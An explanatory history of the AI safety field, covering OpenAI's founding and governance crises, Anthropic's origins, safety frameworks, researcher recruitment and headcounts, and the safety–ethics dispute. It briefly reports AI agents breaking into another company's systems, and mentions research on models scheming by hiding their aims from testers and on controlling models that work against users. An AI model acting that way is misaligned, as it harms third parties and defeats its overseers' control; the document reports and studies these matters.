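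Brockman still wrote that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground". He said that to keep it, OpenAI should try to remain a non-profit, do more serious safety research, and refuse to risk destroying the world in a close race. In the same email he proposed a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020. He also thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad outline, within three years. Musk believed OpenAI would certainly fail against Google unless it joined his car company, Tesla, and he left the board that February.

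### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the founding mission and enriching themselves. The case came to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk told the jury the people who build AGI should not have to earn financial returns, but acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, was a for-profit. He would accept a commercial arm that did not "far exceed the nonprofit", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*.

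Altman argued that only a for-profit could raise enough money to develop powerful AI safely, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He also testified that when the founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI after his death, Musk said perhaps he should pass it to his children.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI (ABC News, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026). On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so the court did not decide whether anyone had broken a founding promise. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August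 2022, depending on the claim (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

OpenAI's lawyers argued on the merits that Musk had himself supported a for-profit subsidiary and that his donations came without conditions. No court has tested these arguments. The emails support the first, since Musk was negotiating for a majority of the shares in 2017, but that does not settle whether OpenAI's donors had agreed to the kind of company it later became.

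### The charter and GPT-2

In April 2018, soon after Musk's departure, OpenAI published a charter in which it promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid concentrating power. It also expected that growing safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research, as Sutskever had foreseen in private. OpenAI worried that a late race to build AGI would leave no time for precautions, so it said that if another careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

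OpenAI would judge which projects were careful, whether they shared its values and how close they were to building AGI. It also used the charter to argue for staying in the race, writing that it had to be at the forefront of AI to have any influence over the technology's effects. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake. The non-profit's board kept control. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023.

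In February 2019, OpenAI withheld a major model over concerns about misuse for the first time. The model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a piece of text fluently for several paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it at first released only a small version, then larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. Between releases, its staff and outside partners looked for misuse and studied how well people could recognise the model's writing.

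Many researchers said OpenAI was withholding the full GPT-2 model for publicity. They pointed out that GPT-2 was an enlarged version of a known design, and that withholding it made it harder for academics to check the claims. Two graduate students published their own copy in August. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Nobody knew in February how people would use the model, so the lack of misuse does not show that the caution was foolish. The larger aim was to establish a habit of checking before release while mistakes would still do little harm. But the students' copy showed that one company can delay a model only until others reproduce it. In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and charged for access, which made abuse easier to stop and brought in revenue.

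### The departures that led to Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who had become OpenAI's head of research, left at the end of 2020. In 2021 he and his colleagues started Anthropic, whose seven founders were all former leaders at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. The founders included his sister Daniela and Chris Olah, who had begun the "Circuits" work on interpretability. Amodei later said the group believed that larger models would keep becoming much more capable and that safety had to be part of building them. He denied that they left over the Microsoft deal and said it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision.

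Anthropic was founded as a public benefit corporation, not a charity, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. It later gave a trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, the power to choose a growing part of its board. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, and FTX made a much larger investment a year later.

Anthropic's founders argued that safety research needs the most capable models, because some dangers appear only in them, and that these models cost more than donors would pay. In the spring of 2022 the company trained the first version of Claude and used it for research without releasing it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Anthropic put Claude on sale in March 2023, explaining that its lead over public systems had shrunk. The delay may be the clearest case of a safety-minded company giving up an early commercial advantage,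 though it lasted less than a year.

### Superalignment and the board crisis

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to control systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Because OpenAI's computing power was growing quickly, that amount would become a much smaller share of the total.

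The team's best-known experiment addressed a weakness of RLHF, which is that people may be unable to judge the answers of a system cleverer than they are. The researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2 in place of people to label examples, then trained the far stronger GPT-4 on those labels, which were often wrong. When the training method also encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own answers where they differed from the labels, the resulting model usually performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It therefore did better than the model that had labelled its examples, but fell short of GPT-4's full ability.

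On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever was one of the four directors who voted to remove him. Bloomberg Government reported that former directors testified in 2026 that the board acted because of a pattern of behaviour concerning honesty and resistance to oversight. Sutskever said he had been considering the problem for about a year. According to The Standard, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had criticised Altman's "do-everything and do it fast" approach in a memo in September 2022. When asked in a deposition whether she thought he was honest by late 2023, she answered, "Not always". Another OpenAI official, Joshua Achiam, testified that Altman had always seemed honest with him.

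Safety played a part in the quarrel, but it is hard to say how much. Helen Toner, a director who worked at CSET, had just co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's delay of Claude. Altman had complained to her about it. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that the board increasingly doubted whether it could oversee the for-profit company just as the stakes for safety were about to rise, according to Piedmont Exedra. But a law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that concern about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal.

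The founders had designed the structure to resist investors, and the board had complete formal authority over the chief executive. It used that authority to remove Altman. But nearly all the staff, many of whom were about to sell shares at a high price, threatened to leave, and Microsoft, an investor, offered to hire them. The board could not withstand their combined pressure, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley resigned, and Sutskever lost his seat.

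Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company closed its Superalignment team less than a year into the team's four-year programme. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research teams. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Former staff told reporters that OpenAI had never delivered the share of computing power it had promised the team. Leike joined Anthropic the same month.

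Rosie Campbell worked on AGI Readiness, another OpenAI safety team, which closed later in 2024. She testified that the company had become steadily more focused on products. She agreed that OpenAI needed Microsoft's computing power for commercial products, but said it did not necessarily need it for its mission. According to NeuronFeed, she also described a breakdown in the company's checks, in which Microsoft offered GPT-4 to users in India through its search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it.

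### "Right to Warn" and the safety frameworks

The departures drew attention to the limits on what former employees could say. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the company's governance team, had refused and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise.

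On 4 June thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. The group argued that AI companies know far more than the public about the dangers of their systems and have strong financial reasons to keep quiet. Ordinary whistleblower protections did not help much, because they covered illegal acts and few laws yet applied to these risks. The group asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed.

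By then the companies had begun to write safety frameworks, which set out in advance what would make them stop. A framework ties the safeguards a company must have in place to the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, borrowing the idea of levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, would need much stronger security and stricter controls on its use, and Anthropic would pause if it did not have these ready.

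OpenAI published a similar policy in December 2023. The policy rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. Only models rated medium or lower after safeguards could be released, and only those rated high or lower could be developed further. Management would make these decisions, and the board could reverse them. Google DeepMind published its own version in May 2024.

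A framework gives a safety team a rule to cite when colleagues want to launch, which the team previously lacked. But the company chooses the tests, grades its own results and can rewrite the rule. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). That summer OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after further incidents, it paused the training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press.

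### Safety-minded founders and the race

Each of these companies helped bring about the next. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they feared what Google would do with DeepMind. Amodei's group left OpenAI and built a competitor, and Musk founded xAI in 2023 after falling out with his former partners. Each new company competed for the same researchers and chips and soon needed investors. The belief that somebody will build dangerous AI anyway becomes truer each time a capable group acts on it. Stuart Russell, whom Musk's lawyers paid $5,000 an hour as an expert witness, told the court that the first company to develop AGI would keep increasing its lead, and that the "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity.

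Defenders of the founders reply that the race would have happened without them. Google had the money, the computers and most of the talent, and its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. In early 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, thought OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google. But Google kept its own chatbots from the public until ChatGPT succeeded, so competition from OpenAI seems to have made it release products sooner, even if the underlying research would have gone ahead.

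There is better evidence that these founders improved safety practice. Their companies paid for RLHF, Constitutional AI and much of the research on interpretability, which needs access to large models. Two competitors published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's, and many companies later promised governments they would publish their own. A purely commercial laboratory would have had less reason to employ people who might resign in public over safety. But most of these practices cost little at the time they were adopted. Anthropic's pledge to pause could have been expensive, and the company withdrew it because of competition.

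Internal messages about release dates could help settle how much the newcomers sped up the race. If Google's executives brought launches forward because of OpenAI, or OpenAI's did so because of Anthropic, then the newcomers' founders made the race faster, whatever else they achieved. The lawsuit revealed some such messages, but mostly from before 2019 and from one company.

Showing that safety teams had a good influence requires examples of a company giving up something valuable while its rivals went ahead. Anthropic's delay of Claude in 2022 is one example, though nobody knows how much an earlier release would have earned. OpenAI gave up more with its pauses in 2026, but these came after its own systems had caused harm, and a company with no special interest in safety might also have stopped at that point.

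xAI's record suggests that a founder's fear of AI does not ensure careful practice. Musk had warned about the danger for longer than most of his competitors, yet xAI's chatbot, Grok, has posted racist messages and produced sexual images of people without their consent, as Axios noted during the trial. The resources a company gives to safety are probably a better guide than its founder's fears. The most useful figure would be the share of computing power that goes to safety research, checked by an outsider. OpenAI promised 20%, but never published how much of it the team received.

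## How researchers were recruited, and how many there are

The companies' safety teams, the non-profits and the university groups all needed recruits, but for most of this period hardly any universities taught the subject, so people in the community built their own route into the field. A typical recruit read about AI risk online, got career advice, took a short course, won a place on a fellowship and then looked for a job.

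### From reader to researcher

Many prominent researchers say that Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, including his very long Harry Potter story, led them into the field, according to Celia Ford's article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* in Transformer, an online magazine about AI. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed, who studies the community, said that later recruits' usual reading included *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's books. Most of these readers had studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics or physics, and some had studied philosophy.

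LessWrong let these readers publish their own ideas and get detailed replies quickly. Its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, became a place for technical work. To join, a researcher has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. The moderators say a job in alignment is not enough. A student without a degree could therefore gain more standing there than a professor who had never posted.

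MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded the careers service 80,000 Hours in Oxford in 2011 and named it after the rough number of hours in a working life. It judges a problem by its importance, tractability (how much progress extra work would bring) and neglectedness (how few people already work on it). Neglectedness matters because the fifth researcher in a field is more likely than the thousandth to find an obvious question that nobody has studied. AI safety was extremely neglected in 2014. Ahmed pointed out on Overthink that the field now has a great deal of money and is no longer neglected, so the success of the advice has weakened one of the reasons for it. The service's job board lists posts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and in the British government.

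Introductory courses came next. BlueDot Impact teaches the basic arguments online, and ARENA teaches the programming skills that alignment research requires. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams, each with its own project. In a reader comment on Transformer, a supporter of the camp recalled a surge of teams wanting to work on interpretability in 2021, the year after Chris Olah and his colleagues began publishing their "Circuits" articles. The commenter had welcomed these teams but later concluded that companies had oversold interpretability. If the commenter remembers correctly, a few attractive articles from a company laboratory changed what beginners across the field chose to study.

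The best-known fellowship is the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which began in 2021 and pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Transformer reported that applications had grown about twentyfold in three years and that MATS was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, which accepts fewer than one applicant in twenty. By the best available estimate, the number of jobs in the field less than tripled over roughly the same period. Some people must have applied more than once, and many would never have taken a job in AI safety. Even so, the field seems to have gone from lacking people who want to do the work to lacking training places and paid jobs for them.

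Personal connections still matter in hiring. Alex Altair, who recently recruited for Dovetail, a small research group, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew, because he had to vet strangers from the internet. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, hired people who had worked at 80,000 Hours and at the field's main donors, and several of its researchers came from AI companies.

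### University centres

Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which opened in 2016, offered a more conventional route. Doctoral students there could work on alignment while earning a degree that computer science departments would recognise. Some of them later founded groups elsewhere. Dylan Hadfield-Menell now runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, and Adam Gleave founded the non-profit FAR.AI.

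Other groups formed around individual professors, such as Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley, David Krueger at Cambridge and Yaodong Yang at Peking University. A group that depends on one person can close quickly. Sam Bowman's alignment group at New York University lasted from 2022 to 2024, and Bowman now works at Anthropic.

Universities struggled to keep such people. A doctoral student in computer science earns roughly a fifth of what OpenAI pays its median technical employee, according to Transformer. By 2025 training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialised chips, which no university could afford, and companies rarely let outsiders see inside their best systems. Krueger, now at the University of Montreal, said many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the newest models. Ford noted that access varies within companies, and that some employees report having little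 more than academics do.

### Ahmed's study of the community

In 2022 Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton (Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang) began to study how this community maintains itself. They described it as an epistemic community, meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They wanted to know how its social life, organisations and research support one another.

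To find out who did AI safety work, they started with the grants of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. They then examined four kinds of activity:

- Online forums and career advice bring people in and give them a common vocabulary.
- Forecasting produces dates and probabilities for advanced AI.
- Research papers turn the community's concerns into technical problems.
- Prize competitions offer money for answers to questions that the sponsors consider important. In September 2022, for example, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own estimates about AI.

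Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, announced a talk by Ahmed on this work alongside a separate project on what alignment researchers do all day. Her remarks about interviews may refer to the second project. She said that most of the people she interviewed were very earnest, and that not all of them considered themselves effective altruists or longtermists. She had noticed something similar in 2019, before the study, when acquaintances wearing effective altruist merchandise told her that they just liked the community. Many seemed mainly to want people with whom they could discuss these ideas without stigma.

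Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups, concerned with effective altruism, existential risk and the far future, had merged into one community whose activities reinforce each other. Forecasts that AI will soon be dangerous make a career change look urgent, the new recruits write papers, and the papers inform further forecasts. Because members had spread into companies, universities and policy organisations, they would keep influencing public debate whatever their critics said. Anyone judging their claims about AI should therefore know how they arrive at them.

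The research team started from a critical position. The paper appeared in a journal issue whose editors argued that a small group of wealthy industrialists limits what computer scientists can say about AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Ahmed is less dismissive than some of her allies. On Overthink, she agreed with a friend that things could get very strange very soon and that not all of the community's work should be thrown out.

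Starting from the Future Fund's grants may have affected the result, because effective altruists ran the fund. A search that begins there will find the part of the field closest to effective altruism, and will find it well connected. A researcher who started from papers at a machine-learning conference would have found more people with no link to the movement. The study provides good evidence that the circle of forums, advice and prizes exists, but much weaker evidence of how many safety researchers belong to it. It also cannot show that their beliefs are wrong, since people can reach a true conclusion through a close-knit group of friends.

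### The charge of insularity

In late 2025, Ford made a similar criticism in the magazine Transformer, arguing that the community had escaped the slowness of academia but had also given up some of the protections academia offers. She was hardly a hostile outsider, since the magazine's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

Researchers left for practical reasons. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. That is a long wait for someone who expects human-level AI within two years. In 2023, Krueger had asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish at the usual conferences. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach. Others said they did not know how to write such papers or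 were too busy.

Ford worries that people who share offices, donors, friends and partners will mistake agreement for evidence. Researchers in language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability ignored the existing literature and reinvented its methods. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute raised a related concern about research on "scheming", in which a model hides its aims from the people testing it. They compared this research with experiments half a century earlier, when scientists hoping to teach apes language read too much into the animals' signs. The papers on scheming came mostly from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected dangerous AI, and Summerfield's team feared that this would bias their interpretation. The team still regarded scheming as a serious risk, which was why they wanted stricter experiments.

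Some insiders agree with at least part of this. *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked each what mistakes the community had made. They did not agree on any one mistake, but the most common answers included excessive insularity and too much reliance on theoretical argument.

Readers of Transformer replied in the comments that the criticism was a few years out of date. One wrote that before ChatGPT, courses had recruited among rationalists and effective altruists because hardly anyone else was interested, but that BlueDot now advertises on LinkedIn. Another said that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference, and that the British institute had organised a conference for academics and offered £15 million in grants, which covered only half of the projects it wanted to support. These readers gave no sources, and at least some of them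 work in the field.

The defenders also have a point about peer review, which Ford concedes is in poor shape in computer science. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and so many have used ChatGPT to do their reviews that one of the largest machine-learning conferences now condemns the practice in its rules. Passing such a review is little evidence that a result is true. It would be more useful to know whether anyone outside the original team has repeated the experiment.

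In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University reports a pilot study in which he looked for such checks in ten papers. Four were on RLHF and the rest on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), interpretability and robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main result, though nine properly discussed their own limitations. With so few papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie, who was arguing for a new code of practice, judged all ten papers himself, and he had no comparison group from the rest of machine learning, where replication may be just as rare. The pilot therefore supports the complaint that too few people check safety research, but it doesn't show that insularity is the cause.

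### Counting the people

Nate Soares estimated that there were fewer than five full-time alignment researchers in 2014. Stephen McAleese, a member of the community, made broader estimates for 2022 and 2025. He counted full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. His technical category covers research on AI systems, and his non-technical category covers policy, governance and advocacy. The growth rates in the last column are calculated from his totals.

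| | 2022 | 2025 | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The total grew by a factor of 2.75 in three years, or about 40% a year. But when McAleese fitted an exponential curve to his data, he got growth of only 21% a year in people and 24% in organisations. At 21% a year, the field would take more than three and a half years to double, compared with about two years at 40%.

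Much of the gap arises because the figures count different people. His fitted rates cover only technical work, which grew by about 26% a year between the two estimates. The 40% figure also includes policy and advocacy, which grew fivefold. His curve also starts in 2010, so it includes a decade of slow growth before the rapid rise from about 2020.

McAleese's method of building the curve probably lowers the growth rate further. His list gives each organisation a founding year and a single headcount, and his graphs seem to use that headcount for every year since the founding. By that method, there were already 56 technical researchers in 2014, including 30 at DeepMind, which is a 2025 figure. Soares counted only full-time alignment work, but that can hardly explain a difference of more than tenfold. If the true number rose from five in 2014 to 620 in 2025, McAleese's exact technical total,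 it grew by an average of about 55% a year. The 40% may be slightly too high, because he compiled a new list for 2025 and could have found organisations that he had missed three years earlier.

McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. A researcher at CHAI objected that this method leaves out people who work on safety in ordinary university departments or companies, and McAleese agreed that he had counted only people at AI safety organisations. The researcher also noted that many Chinese groups were missing and that CHAI had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, not the 10 listed.

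Other errors make the total too high. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The list has 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of its research concerned the risks of very advanced AI. The list also includes the AI Now Institute, which is better known for work on present harms. Most people who commented on the estimate still thought it was too low.

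The list has faults, but it gives a rough idea of where technical researchers work. Universities account for about 130 of the 620, and DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for 90 between them. The largest single employer is the British government's institute, with 50. More than half work at non-profits, start-ups and training programmes, many of which did not exist before 2021.

### Counting the papers

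Conference papers provide a second measure, which includes academics whom McAleese missed. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, with Serena Oduro, 2026) examined 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language processing and three the ethics of AI.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
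| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers rose 38-fold in five years, slightly more than doubling each year on average. The conferences nearly tripled in size, so safety's share of conference papers is the fairer measure. That share rose about 13-fold, or 67% a year on average, and most of the increase came after 2023.

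There were too many papers to read individually, so Silva used language models to classify them by title and abstract. One model sorted every paper into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, and kept any doubtful case that might be about safety or ethics. A second model checked whether each of the 3,172 papers in the safety group had safety as a main aim or only mentioned it in passing. It removed almost a third, leaving 2,182 for the six years.

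To test the labels, the researchers had a model from another developer label samples of the papers. It agreed with the original model 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper in the first round, but only 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main aim. Most papers passed this second test, so the models would often have agreed by chance. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.46. One of the researchers then examined the 34 disagreements about aims and judged the original model correct in 29. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but errors of this size could not produce a 38-fold rise.

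The definition of safety matters more. Silva chose a narrow one, centred on highly capable systems and on dangers such as misuse and loss of control. It counts a paper about tricking a language model as safety, but a similar paper about tricking an image recogniser as reliability. A researcher who switched from image recognisers to language models between 2020 and 2025 therefore became a safety researcher by this measure without changing methods or motives. Interpretability counts as safety even when the network studied is a toy. It accounts for 35% of the safety papers, or 72% when combined with red-teaming and alignment training. Only 28 papers in six years, or 1.3%, mainly concerned biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, deceptive models or ways of controlling a model that might be working against its users.

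Silva and Oduro are critics of the field who wrote the paper to argue that it neglects harm to Black people. But their figures support the field's defenders on one point, because 97% of the safety papers appeared at ordinary machine-learning and language conferences, where outsiders review them. The count leaves out workshops, preprints, forum posts and company reports, where the least reviewed work appears, so it could not have shown whether a separate community avoids conferences.

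The number of papers has grown much faster than the number of people counted as safety researchers, most likely because mainstream researchers took up the subject once language models were widespread, without joining a safety organisation or taking part in the community's forums and fellowships. Some may have relabelled work they would have done anyway, a worry Open Philanthropy had raised about grant applicants in 2017. If this continues, a list of safety organisations will cover a shrinking share of the research.

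## The dispute between AI safety and AI ethics

While the safety community was building its forums and fellowships, researchers in AI ethics were studying the harm that AI systems were already causing. The two fields developed in the same decade, often in the same computer science departments. But AI ethics began with different cases, and some of its best-known members came to see AI safety as an obstacle to their work.

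### How AI ethics began

AI ethics took shape when companies and public agencies started using machine learning to make decisions about people. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. COMPAS's maker replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending regardless of the defendant's race.

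Both claims could be true at once. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in group B. A program flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. It therefore flags 50 people in group A, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40% of those who will not reoffend. In group B it flags 20 people, 8 of them wrongly, which is 10% of those who will not reoffend. Computer scientists soon proved that when the underlying rates differ, a program that makes mistakes cannot in general be fair by all these measures. Somebody has to choose which unfairness to accept, and researchers in AI ethics wanted to know who was making that choice and who was harmed by it.

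In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong about more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. They presented the work at the first meeting of the conference now called FAccT, for Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) treat FAccT and another conference founded that year, AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), as the field's main venues. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety alone.

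The two groups also explain failures differently. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), safety researchers often blame a wrongly specified objective, while ethics researchers look at the society that produced the data and uses the system. Safety researchers want the system to do what its designers intend, but ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose intentions those are.

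### "Stochastic Parrots"

By 2020 Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team. With the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington, they wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", about the race to build ever larger language models. Training such models uses a lot of energy, and the people most exposed to climate change are often those who benefit least from the models. The training text comes from the internet, where some groups write far more than others, and nobody can properly document a collection of that size. The title refers to the way a language model strings words together according to how they appeared in its training data, without meaning anything by them. Readers supply the meaning themselves, so they may also trust a fluent text as if a person had written it.

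Late in 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She set conditions for staying, and the company replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who led AI research there, said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of breaking its security rules. The paper appeared at FAccT in March. The press report *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter* later described the paper's authors as "pushed out of Google", though Bender and McMillan-Major had not worked there. Whichever account of Gebru's departure is right, researchers in AI ethics had a warning about company research teams more than three years before OpenAI closed its Superalignment team.

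In December 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. These foundations were better known for supporting civil rights and social justice than for work on existential risk. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI about eight times as much in a single grant.

### The reply to the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", whose four authors responded on 31 March in a statement published by DAIR (2023). They supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They wrote that the letter was about imagined "powerful digital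 minds" and addressed none of the existing harms, including exploitative labour, mass data theft and the concentration of power in a few companies.

They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold them accountable for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". She also said the letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters. The largest in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave about $4.2 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

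Despite the tone of the dispute, both sides agreed that unelected technology executives should not decide how AI develops and that the race to build it was not inevitable. They differed over what made the race dangerous.

### The three charges and the answers to them

The first charge, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, is older than ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, reported this worry about stories of superintelligence, and in June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Huw Price, a co-founder of CSER, replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason for somebody to study extinction, but it does not settle how much attention the subject should take from other work.

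Another answer is that the two kinds of harm are connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing systems could make other catastrophes more likely through their effects on society and politics. If so, even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to care about today's systems. Ethics researchers may not welcome this argument, since it justifies their work by its effect on a problem that other people are trying to solve.

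The second charge is that warnings about all-powerful AI help the companies that sell it by making their products sound impressive. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", added that such language shifts responsibility from the people who built the machine to the machine itself. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, ask whether the warnings produced the hype. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more worried. They also point out that companies express strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands, and that OpenAI's agreements with departing staff restricted criticism of every kind. A company using talk of extinction to distract from immediate harms would have had less reason to silence people who talked about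 extinction.

These are fair points about 2023, but the founding of OpenAI gives the critics more support, since fear of AI helped to create the company. This doesn't mean the fear was insincere or mistaken.

The third charge concerns the ideas behind the research. Gebru and Torres (2024) use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* lists as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of these movements look forward to radically improved people or a vast future population in space. Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build AGI through the TESCREAL movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the racism and contempt for disabled people in eugenics survive in the movement to build AGI, and that members of this movement use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

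Some of the history is hard to dismiss. In January 2023 Nick Bostrom, a leading transhumanist who wrote *Superintelligence*, apologised for a racist email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in the 1990s. Defenders reply that people can accept one idea in the bundle without the others, as Shazeda Ahmed's interviews with safety researchers suggest. The case for preventing extinction also doesn't depend on any view about trillions of future people, because extinction would kill everyone alive. An argument's origins may be a reason to check it for prejudice, but they are not evidence that an AI system will accept being switched off.

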